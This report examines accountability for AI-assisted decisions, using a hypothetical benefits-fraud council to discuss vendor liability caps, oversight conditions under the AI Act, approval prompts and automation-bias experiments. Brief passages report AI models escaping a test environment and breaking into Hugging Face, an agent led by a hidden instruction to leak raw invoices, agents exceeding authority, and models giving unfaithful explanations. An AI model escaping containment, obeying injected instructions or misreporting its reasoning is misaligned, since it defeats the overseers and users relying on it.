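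Only two of the 86 suppliers promised to indemnify the user in return if an output infringed someone's copyright. In 36 cases, the user had to promise not to infringe anyone's rights when using the product. Users often cannot know whether they are keeping that promise, because a model's outputs are partly random and nobody tells users which protected works the outputs resemble. Newman and Sawicki borrow Elish's term and call these users "copyright crumple zones".

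The study mostly leaves out products for large organisations, whose terms depend on private contracts, and it assesses the clauses under American law. But the terms for businesses appear to follow a similar pattern. According to the trade publication Reworked, the major suppliers to businesses do not guarantee that outputs are accurate, exclude indirect losses and typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees.

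A cap like that can leave a customer with nearly all of a large loss. Suppose the council pays its vendor €60,000 a year, and a faulty update costs the council €2 million in compensation and legal fees. If the cap holds, the council bears €1.94 million even if it proves the vendor was at fault.

Developers' terms contain similar limits. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), a study of AI coding tools, quotes a clause that limits Anthropic's total liability to the amount the customer paid or $100, whichever is greater. OpenAI gives business customers some protection against claims over outputs, but not if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features. That condition is easier to defend than a general disclaimer, because the customer decides whether to leave a filter on.

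The clause requiring users to verify outputs affects supervisors most. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use required users to evaluate outputs for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing them. All six services in the study by Pandit and colleagues made users solely responsible for outputs, and none explained how users could fulfil that responsibility.

Each organization can pass such a duty on to the next. The model company tells the vendor to verify the outputs, the vendor tells the council, and the council tells the caseworker, who has 54 seconds per flag. No one has to work out how long a proper check takes. The caseworker signed neither contract, but checking the outputs is now part of the job.

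Contracts don't always favour the supplier this heavily. *Contracting around AI*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes "AI addenda", extra terms that may require a vendor to make commitments about matters such as bias. A national health service is likely to get better terms this way than a small council. Courts can also disregard what a contract says about the parties' roles. Cobbe and colleagues note that, in data protection cases, the EU's Court of Justice has consistently given more weight to who actually controls the processing of personal data.

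### What deployers know and choose

There is a serious case for leaving many duties with the deployer. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that the developer of a general-purpose model often cannot foresee the harm it will cause. Customers can use the same model to write children's stories or screen tenants, and tests on the model alone are a poor guide to how it will perform once someone has adapted it to either task. The law usually limits liability to foreseeable harm, which is why telephone makers aren't liable for crimes that people plan over the phone. Wang and colleagues therefore want regulators to focus on the uses of AI systems and their consequences.

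The council does know things that no supplier can, including the benefit rules, the claimants, and what happens to a family that loses a payment. It also decided that one person should check 400 flags in six hours, and it could have seen that this was too many without knowing any trade secrets. Most importantly, it chose to buy the system. It could have asked for test results and decided not to buy if the vendor refused. If it bought the system to save on staff, it has benefited from the risk it took.

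This is a strong argument for holding the council responsible as an organisation, but a weak one for blaming the caseworker, who did not choose the system or set the workload. The case against the council is also somewhat weaker if every vendor offers similar terms, because the council could then reject those terms only by going without the technology.

Wang and colleagues do not want to exempt suppliers either, noting that suppliers keep access to the core components of their systems, can still control what they release, and have great market power. The comparison with telephones is also limited, because a telephone maker gives up control of the phone when it sells it, whereas a company that offers its model as a service handles every request and can change or withdraw the model. The comparison works better for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot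 update or monitor copies on other people's machines, so whoever runs a copy gains much of the control, but not the knowledge of how the model was trained.

### Agents that choose their own steps

An AI agent is a system that can carry out a task by itself instead of only giving advice. Reed and colleagues distinguish the human user's "goal autonomy", which is setting the goal, from the agent's "solution autonomy", which is deciding how to reach it. The agent can call on other AI systems and tools, change its plan as it learns more, and take actions such as making payments.

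Suppose the council replaces the fraud score with an agent and tells it to reduce overpayments. The agent could decide which records to search, use another company's address-checking tool, write to a claimant and suspend the payment. The caseworker used to see the score and make a decision before a claimant lost the benefit, but might now see only a list of payments the agent has already suspended.

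Agents make the accountability horizon harder to map. Cobbe and colleagues observed in 2023 that a supply chain can differ each time it runs, so its full structure may become visible only after it has produced a result. An agent chooses some of the companies involved, so the council and the vendor may both be unable to list them beforehand.

Asking the agent afterwards may not help much, because language models can give plausible explanations that don't match how they reached a decision. Reed and colleagues add that an agent's behaviour may drift as it interacts with its surroundings, so tests done before purchase become less informative over time.

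Developers don't always have full control either. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to news reports that Cen and colleagues collected. OpenAI had far better access to those models than any customer would have.

The deployer does keep one important form of control, which is deciding what the agent may do. Reed and colleagues argue that organisations must set technical limits on an agent's actions, not just review its decisions. The council could let the agent recommend suspensions but give it no access to the payment system. If the council grants that access anyway, it will struggle to blame a wrongful suspension entirely on the supplier.

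But a contract can make the deployer bear the loss even when the agent exceeds limits the deployer carefully set. PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk*, a blog post by an AI security company, quotes several such terms. The software company Docker disclaims liability for the actions of AI agents "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable". The American bank Chase holds anyone who lets an agent act for them responsible for its errors, even if the agent "exceeds the authority you gave it".

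## What would a supervisor need in order to carry out the duty?

A supervisor can prevent harm only if they can change the outcome, know when to change it, stay attentive, and want to do the job properly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls these conditions causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, and holds that effective oversight requires all four. A supervisor also needs time and organisational authority, since either can be missing even when the other conditions are met.

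### Six conditions and how they fail

Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the risk. How much a supervisor needs depends on the job. Someone who supervises a factory robot may need a stop button, but someone who oversees a tool that assesses university applications may only need to override its recommendations and report problems to the provider. Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button, as causal power. The caseworker's option to reject a flag would be a pseudo-option if the council's payment system stopped the benefit as soon as the flag appeared, and rejecting it only started a refund weeks later.

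Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the monitoring part of this into whether the information is available, whether the supervisor can notice it, and whether they interpret it correctly. In the earlier example, the system flags a newly married claimant whose surname no longer matches her tax record. The caseworker could miss the error because the screen shows only a score, because the mismatch is on a fourth tab that nobody has time to open, or because nobody explained that such mismatches are often innocent.

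A supervisor needs self-control, which here means being able to choose an action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. Telling that person to concentrate will not restore the self-control that the job has removed.

A supervisor with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Lazy or prejudiced supervisors lack these intentions, but an employer can also weaken them in a conscientious supervisor. If the council gives the caseworker a savings target, every rejected flag makes the target harder to meet. If caseworkers must write a report whenever they reject a flag but not when they approve one, some will approve flags they doubt.

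Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that undermines the other conditions. It should be a separate condition because it depends on volume. A well-trained caseworker with a good screen could judge any one of the day's 400 flags correctly but not have time to judge them all. A caseworker with a reject button also lacks the organisational authority to use it if a manager routinely reverses rejections or questions anyone who rejects more than a few.

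A person can keep the title of supervisor despite all of these failures. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control", in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles people play while AI systems run, counts someone as an overseer only if the organisation has systematically prepared them and they are in a position to monitor the system and intervene. People without the means to prevent harm would not meet that definition, nor would someone who clicks "approve" on every decision without real judgement.

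According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also determine moral responsibility, so a supervisor who lacks one of them is not morally responsible for failing to reduce the risk. Bad intentions are not an excuse, and a caseworker who could have checked a claim properly but did not bother is still responsible. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much power or knowledge is enough in a given job, so the test is a list of questions with no passing threshold. A supervisor may also meet the conditions for only part of a job, as when the caseworker has the capacity to judge only 30 of the day's 400 claims.

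### Who supplies the five abilities in Article 14?

Sterz and colleagues match their conditions to the five abilities that Article 14(4) of the AI Act requires providers to enable. The table adds what each party in the council example would have to contribute.

| Ability | Condition | Vendor (provider) | Council (deployer) | Caseworker (supervisor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Epistemic access | Discloses limits and error rates | Trains staff and tells them which decisions claimants overturned on appeal | Learns the limits and reports anomalies |
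| Remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access, self-control | Designs a screen that does not steer users towards approval | Sets a workload that leaves time to think | Forms a view of the claim before accepting the score |
| Interpret the output | Epistemic access | Explains what a score means | Teaches the benefit rules | Compares the score with the file |
| Disregard or override the output | Causal power, self-control | Builds an override that takes effect before the payment stops | Permits rejections and stands by them | Rejects doubtful flags |
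| Intervene or stop the system | Causal power, self-control | Builds a safe way to stop | Decides who may stop it and what happens to waiting claims | Stops it or alerts someone who can |

The caseworker cannot acquire any of these abilities alone. Even forming an independent view of a claim takes time that only the council can grant.

Article 14's list also omits time and has little equivalent to fitting intentions, since the law deals mainly with what people do. Sterz and colleagues point out that the list covers a system's output but not its input. If the tax record behind a score is a year out of date, a caseworker who understands the score perfectly may still approve a wrong flag.

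*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a legal and economic analysis of oversight, says that until the Act's high-risk duties apply, only contracts are likely to settle whether the human fallback is real.

### What one person can catch in six hours

Suppose a proper review takes 12 minutes. The caseworker must open the file, compare it with the tax record, and perhaps phone the claimant. In six hours, the caseworker can review 30 of the 400 flags, or 7.5%. To meet the deadline, the caseworker approves the other 370 unread.

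Suppose also that 5% of the flags are wrong, which makes 20 errors a day. If the caseworker picks the 30 files at random, they will contain 1.5 errors on average. A caseworker who detects 80% of the errors in those files will catch 1.2 a day and miss 18.8. On about one day in five, the 30 files will contain no errors, so the system will look faultless.

The general formula is:

expected errors caught = errors × share properly reviewed × detection rate

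With the council's figures, that is 20 × 0.075 × 0.8 = 1.2. The formula assumes that the reviewed files are as likely to contain errors as the rest. If the vendor's software could pick out the most doubtful flags, the supervisor would catch more errors in the same 30 reviews.

Reviewing every flag properly would take 80 hours of work a day, which would require 14 people working six hours each. The next table changes one factor at a time.

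| Change | Who can make it | Caught per day | Missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 1.2 | 18.8 |
| The caseworker finds every error in the 30 files | Caseworker | 1.5 | 18.5 |
| A better screen cuts a proper review to 6 minutes | Vendor | 2.4 | 17.6 |
| A second caseworker joins | Council | 2.4 | 17.6 |
| The system makes half as many errors | Vendor, perhaps with the model company | 0.6 | 9.4 |
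| 14 caseworkers review every flag | Council | 16 | 4 |

The vendor largely controls the number of errors through the threshold and the choice of model, though the quality of the council's records also affects it. The council decides what share of flags get a proper review, because it sets staffing and hours. All three parties influence the detection rate, which is the only term the caseworker can do much about. Every ten working days, perfect work by the caseworker would spare three more honest claimants, but the system would still wrongly stop 185 payments.

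The caseworker could instead spend 54 seconds on each of the 400 flags. If this quick look found more than 6% of the errors, it would catch more than careful review of 30 files, so skimming is not necessarily negligent. But skimming would find mainly the obvious mistakes, and a hurried caseworker may also reject correct flags.

Assuming a 5% error rate favors the vendor. In the earlier example of a system that classified 97% of claims correctly, 77% of the flags were wrong. At that rate, the caseworker would catch about 18 errors a day and miss about 289. The caseworker would find that most of the 30 reviewed flags were wrong and would have good reason to report the problem. A low error rate is much harder for one caseworker to notice.

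### Cheap flags and costly attention

If the vendor doubles the number of flags to 800 and the error rate stays the same, the caseworker still has time for only 30 reviews and still catches 1.2 errors a day. The number missed rises from 18.8 to 38.8 a day because the caseworker has no time to review more flags.

Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes a general pattern in which an organisation makes many more decisions without adding reviewers, who keep their posts but can no longer do the job. Another AI output may cost very little, but accountability usually requires someone to examine the particular case, which takes attention, expertise and authority. The article's example is Cigna, an American health insurer whose doctors reportedly denied claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

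In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this economically with two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying the result can fall. They note that the first popular AI products made things people could check in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code. As systems take on longer tasks, checking becomes the scarce resource, and companies have an incentive to use the output unchecked because they keep the gains while others share the risk.

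A council that bought the system to save on staff will not want to pay for proper reviews. If a caseworker costs €30 an hour, each proper review costs €6. Reviewing all 400 flags would cost €2,400 a day, or about €528,000 over 220 working days, nearly nine times the €60,000 a year that the council pays its vendor in the earlier example.

But €6 is also small compared with a family's benefit payment. This council's shortage of attention is the result of a budget decision. Catalini and colleagues treat human biology as the limit on verification, which may be right for a whole economy full of AI agents, but the council could hire more people or ask the vendor for fewer flags. It could also use a second AI system to check the first, although Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots and create false confidence.

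### Skill that fades with disuse

A supervisor who passes the test on the first day may fail it two years later. Before the council bought the system, the caseworker investigated claims from start to finish and learned what real fraud looked like. Now the system does the searching. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that supervisors keep their skill by doing the work that AI takes over, so better AI can weaken oversight. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial automation in 1983.

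*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that relies on both an automated checker and human expertise. While the checker works, a better one reduces the benefit of extra human skill, so the organisation spends less on practice. In the paper's numerical illustration, an organisation with a weaker checker detects 86.8% of errors in normal times and 75.0% when the checker first fails. For an organisation with a better checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%. The managers in the model foresee this loss of skill but decide that preventing it costs too much.

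These figures come from chosen assumptions, and there is less evidence from real workplaces. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss. Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI by 19 experienced doctors in Poland. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% in the three months after.

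The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients could explain the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports further criticisms, including that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a prospective trial with 13 doctors and 5,013 procedures, found no significant change in the doctors' unaided polyp detection after they had used AI. Skill loss among people who supervise AI is therefore plausible but not established.

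Older industries require regular practice. Gan and Gan report that in the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. The AI Act requires deployers to appoint skilled supervisors but does not specify how those supervisors should keep their skill once AI does the routine work.

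New staff may never acquire the skill. Catalini and colleagues argue that people become experts by doing routine work, so automating junior jobs leaves fewer people who can later check the machines. A caseworker who joins the council after the fraud system arrives may never investigate a claim from scratch.

### Approving an agent's actions

A person whose job title is supervisor may be asked to approve some of an AI agent's steps. The supervisor sees a short request, such as permission to send a file, and clicks yes to allow the step or no to veto it.

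An agent's request for approval may not contain what the supervisor needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, but the action is forbidden because of what happened several steps earlier.

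In one experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, but 24.2% when the screen showed the original instruction and linked the pending action to the earlier steps. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the fuller one. The fuller prompt helped supervisors understand what they were approving, but it also took more of their time.

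The provider controls what the approval prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of problems with agents' access to files, found that these prompts show commands instead of their effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

Frequent prompts also wear down attention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners about how they handle these prompts. Of 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. One practitioner complained in an interview that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of prompts. Most of the commands they approve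 are probably safe, so the figure alone does not prove inattention, but in the company's test people blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions grew longer.

The approver is often also the person who wants the task finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) observes that users must pursue their own goals while judging whether each step is safe. A savings target creates the same conflict of roles for the caseworker.

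Even the veto may have limited effect. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises Article 14(4) for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and stop or reverse its actions. Some actions cannot be reversed, such as sending a letter to a claimant. Refusing one command may not stop the agent from trying another way to reach the same result, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

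*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that supervisors cannot carry out the duty just by being more diligent. Checking every action removes the independence that made the agent worth using, while checking only overall patterns reveals some harms too late. In the paper's example, an agent manages a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings it classifies as unimportant. Each refusal looks reasonable, but together they cut a student off from supervision.

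They propose that people set rules and limits before the agent starts. In their account, the provider must supply a system that people can oversee, and the deployer has a separate duty to assign a competent person to oversee it. They conclude that an organisation should postpone using a high-risk agent if current technology cannot meet the requirements for it. A council would go against this advice if it let an agent suspend benefits and gave a caseworker only a stream of approval prompts.

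## Do human supervisors catch the errors they are assigned to catch?

Supervisors catch some errors but miss many. In experiments, people missed many errors even when they had time to check and knew the system could be wrong. Giving the council's caseworker more time would help, but it might not be enough. Psychologists have studied automation bias as a cause of such misses since the 1990s.

### Early experiments on automation bias

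In *Automation*, a report for NASA from the late 1990s, Linda Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They steered with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map could not.

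The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students without an aid missed 0.18 of those six on average, while students who had one missed 2.44. Psychologists call it an omission error when a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction although better information contradicts it, as when a caseworker approves a flag on an honest claim. The aid gave six wrong instructions, and students with the aid followed 3.92 of them on average.

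Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. So an organisation can be right to buy such a system even though its staff become worse at noticing the system's errors.

Skitka also investigated whether people see conflicting information and dismiss it, or never look for it. In three further studies, participants read scenarios that stated how reliable a computer and a set of traditional gauges were, and they showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people who follow wrong instructions usually don't look for other information. If so, the caseworker is more likely to notice a claimant's change of surname when the tax record is beside the score than when it is on the fourth tab.

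Another experiment in the series tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Neither a second person nor the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions made a measurable difference. Teaching the students about both types of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omission errors.

The AI Act relies on similar measures. Providers must enable supervisors to remain aware of automation bias, and two people must confirm certain biometric matches. Skitka's results suggest that awareness helps but that many errors remain. The results are weaker evidence against the two-person rule, because the Act requires each person to confirm the match separately, whereas the students shared a task and only one could press the buttons.

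### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and were shown a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these supposed AI ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

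| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms without advice. Another simulated study, with 223 health professionals, did include a baseline. Wrong AI advice pushed their diagnostic accuracy significantly below it, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education.

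A newer mammography study also recorded where readers looked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that nothing was there. The readers also looked at those images less. This fits Skitka's explanation that people stop searching, and it suggests that a low fraud score could be as misleading as a high one.

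Experience may offer some protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. But each group had only three readers, and in the mammography experiment even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after bad advice.

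The people who benefit most from an AI system may also be the least able to notice its mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood disorders but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of that benefit.

### Overriding good advice

A supervisor can also do harm by rejecting correct outputs. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. Participants overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and about 28% of the right advice. Right advice was three times as common, so roughly two-thirds of all overrides were mistakes. Even if every override of wrong advice led to the right answer, participants were correct about 64% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by accepting all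 the advice.

The researchers also varied how much the interface showed about the advice. Richer interfaces changed how often people followed the advice but did not help them tell good advice from bad. In one condition, participants accepted more of the right advice than in another (77.4% against 67.8%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%).

The earlier calculation for the council assumed that the caseworker detects 80% of the errors in the 30 files reviewed each day. At the experiment's rate of 39%, the caseworker would catch an average of about 0.6 errors a day instead of 1.2. If the caseworker also rejected correct flags at the rate seen in the experiment, about eight fraudulent claims a day would be missed. A trained caseworker should do better, but the council would have to measure how much better.

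Doctors can also gain too little from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model achieved a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. (The models of 2024 are now well out of date, so the gap would probably be larger today.)

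### Bias that no single case reveals

Hiring raises a different problem, because a supervisor may approve a series of reasonable choices that add up to discrimination. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to select candidates for 16 jobs using simulated AI recommendations. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men.

Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI moderately favoured one group, so did participants, and when its bias was severe, their choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Some participants followed biased advice even though they considered it poor or unimportant.

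The candidates were equally qualified, so no single choice was an obvious error. The discrimination became visible only when the researchers counted the choices. If the council's system flags too many people from one ethnic group, a caseworker who sees one claim at a time may never notice, but the vendor and the council could find the pattern in their records.

Wilson and colleagues found that people who took a test of implicit racial associations before screening were up to 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and job status. However, taking the test did not remove the AI's influence.

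### Green's review and later evidence

The evidence was already discouraging by 2022. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. He wrote that the policies therefore create a false sense of security, make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, and help vendors and agencies avoid accountability. He wanted agencies to show that their oversight works before relying on it.

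Later research supports much of this but also shows when people improve results. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help in tasks where people were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. As AI systems improve, they become better than people at more tasks, so there are more tasks where working together tends to hurt.

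In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a research overview, gives the example of a hospital where the AI is right in 90% of cases and the doctors in 80%. If each diagnosis is a yes or a no, and a doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the two will disagree in 26 of 100 cases. The AI will be right in 18 of those and the doctor in 8. A doctor who always insists on their own view will therefore correct 8 of the AI's 10 errors but introduce 18 new ones, making the hospital's diagnoses worse. To improve the results, the doctor must know when to overrule the AI, and that usually requires information the AI lacks.

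Workers at an American child-welfare hotline had such information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied them in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which In-Mind's overview cites as a promising example. The workers decided which reports of maltreatment to investigate, using a risk score, the caller's account and the family's history. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and the workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation in those cases, even when an override needed a superior's approval. This is the closest evidence to the council's situation, and it contradicts the strongest version of Green's claim. But the council's caseworker usually sees only a score and has 54 seconds.

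Well-chosen information on the screen can also help. The fuller approval prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested gave people facts they needed to judge each request, which may be why it worked when richer presentations of an AI's advice did not.

Timing matters too. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested "counter-explanations", which give reasons the AI's answer might be wrong. Showing them only to users whose trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and improved the accuracy of final decisions by 8–20%. Showing them all the time worked less well, and in one setting users with high trust did worse than if they had seen none. If all 400 flags carried a warning, reviewers would probably soon start ignoring it.

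### How far the laboratory resembles the workplace

The percentages from these experiments do not transfer directly to workplaces. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the radiologists in the mammography study were responding to a simulated product, not a tool that a clinic had adopted. The simulated AI was also wrong in 30% of the later cases. People who meet that many errors in practice might learn to distrust the system, or their employer might stop using it.

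Other differences make laboratory studies overstate how well supervisors catch errors. Participants usually work for an hour or so and know they are being studied, whereas a caseworker does the job every day, under a quota, and may go for weeks without learning that an approved flag was wrong. It is also harder to stay alert for rare errors.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that found no sign that doctors were copying the AI. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not, and diagnoses, test ordering and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that doctors do not always adopt an AI system's output, but weaker evidence that they catch its errors, because the researchers did not plant wrong assessments to see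 whether anyone would notice.

Wrong advice has misled students, radiologists and people screening job applicants, so the council should expect it to mislead its staff too, though it cannot know how often without testing. One inexpensive test would be to slip some flagged claims that the council knows to be honest into the caseworker's queue and count how many the caseworker rejects.

### Does accountability make supervisors more careful?

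If people check more carefully when they know they will have to answer for their decisions, that is a practical reason to hold supervisors to account, even if others have more control. The best evidence that they do comes from another simulated-flight experiment with students, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran in 2000. Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

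A later experiment by Shah and Bliss (2017), *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers had made accountable. Accountability therefore made up for much of the aid's unreliability.

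The result for professionals is less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), studied airline pilots in a flight simulator and found that imposing accountability on them had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots already know that their licence and their life depend on their work, so an extra interview with a researcher may add little to their sense of accountability. Pilots who said they already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. The researchers found this link only after the experiment, and it may just mean that careful pilots also feel more accountable.

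Few researchers have followed this up. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only the two student experiments on accountability in work with automation, and ran a small one of his own. Forty people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the others believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The game did not test whether people catch a system's errors, so the study is not a replication of the 2000 result. Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long the effects last, since most experiments have been short.

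The kind of accountability also matters. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability helps most when people learn, before they decide, that they will have to justify themselves, and when they do not know what their audience wants to hear. The council's caseworker knows that the manager wants 400 flags cleared and money saved, so accountability to that manager could make the caseworker approve more flags. Disciplining the caseworker after a scandal would not meet the first condition unless the caseworker had expected from the start to answer for accuracy.

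The students in the flight experiments could always find the right answer by looking at their gauges, and accountability gave them a reason to look. Holding supervisors accountable does not give them a test result that the vendor keeps secret, or the 80 hours they would need to review a day's flags properly. The experiments therefore support holding supervisors accountable for checks they can carry out, but give no reason to think that blame improves checks they cannot carry out.

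### Feeling responsible without a real choice

A supervisor who has no real choice may also stop feeling responsible. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 people, who each monitored a simulated delivery drone in videos of ten short flights. Thirty seconds into each video, an alarm signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

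A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. During the first nine flights, the right action was always available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one. They then rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they, the system and its developer were for the crash.

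People with a single option felt less responsible than people in any other group. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. None of these ratings differed significantly among the groups with two, four or six options. The developer's rated responsibility did not differ between groups. The paper's abstract reports the same result for the AI system's responsibility, but the detailed results include a significant difference between the groups with one option and six.

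The single option also produced the best and fastest decisions on the first nine flights. Cutting six options to four or two did not significantly improve accuracy. The AI's restrictions improved safety only when they left the human with nothing to decide, which Faas and colleagues see as a dilemma. It is unclear what the human adds if the AI is reliable enough to be trusted with that restriction, and the human cannot correct the AI if it is not.

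Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this option a pseudo-choice and argue that oversight based on such choices should not satisfy the AI Act.

The final flight also gives a reason to doubt that feeling responsible is evidence of control. Nobody could have prevented that crash, yet people who had a choice of actions felt more responsible for it than people who had none. Part of the difference may come from the earlier flights, on which people with more options had made more mistakes. But the result suggests that a few extra buttons may be enough to make a supervisor feel at fault. If so, Elish's concern that people who blame themselves may not use their legal rights would apply to supervisors who only appeared to have control.

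The participants were not drone operators, and nobody suffered from their mistakes. Faas and colleagues also asked only about the participant, the system and the developer, leaving out the company that would employ a real drone supervisor. In the council's case, the employer set the workload.

### The causes of bias and the duties in the AI Act

Many of the causes of automation bias lie with the deployer, but the AI Act mentions the bias only in Article 14, as part of an awareness duty placed on providers. Article 26, which covers deployers, does not mention it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) call this an asymmetry.

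The psychological research that Laux and Ruschemeier review links automation bias to many factors. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training, the working environment and what staff must answer for. Tiredness and conscientiousness depend on the individual, though the deployer can influence tiredness through working hours and conscientiousness through whom it appoints. The provider can warn about automation bias in its manual, but it cannot reduce the caseworker's 400 flags.

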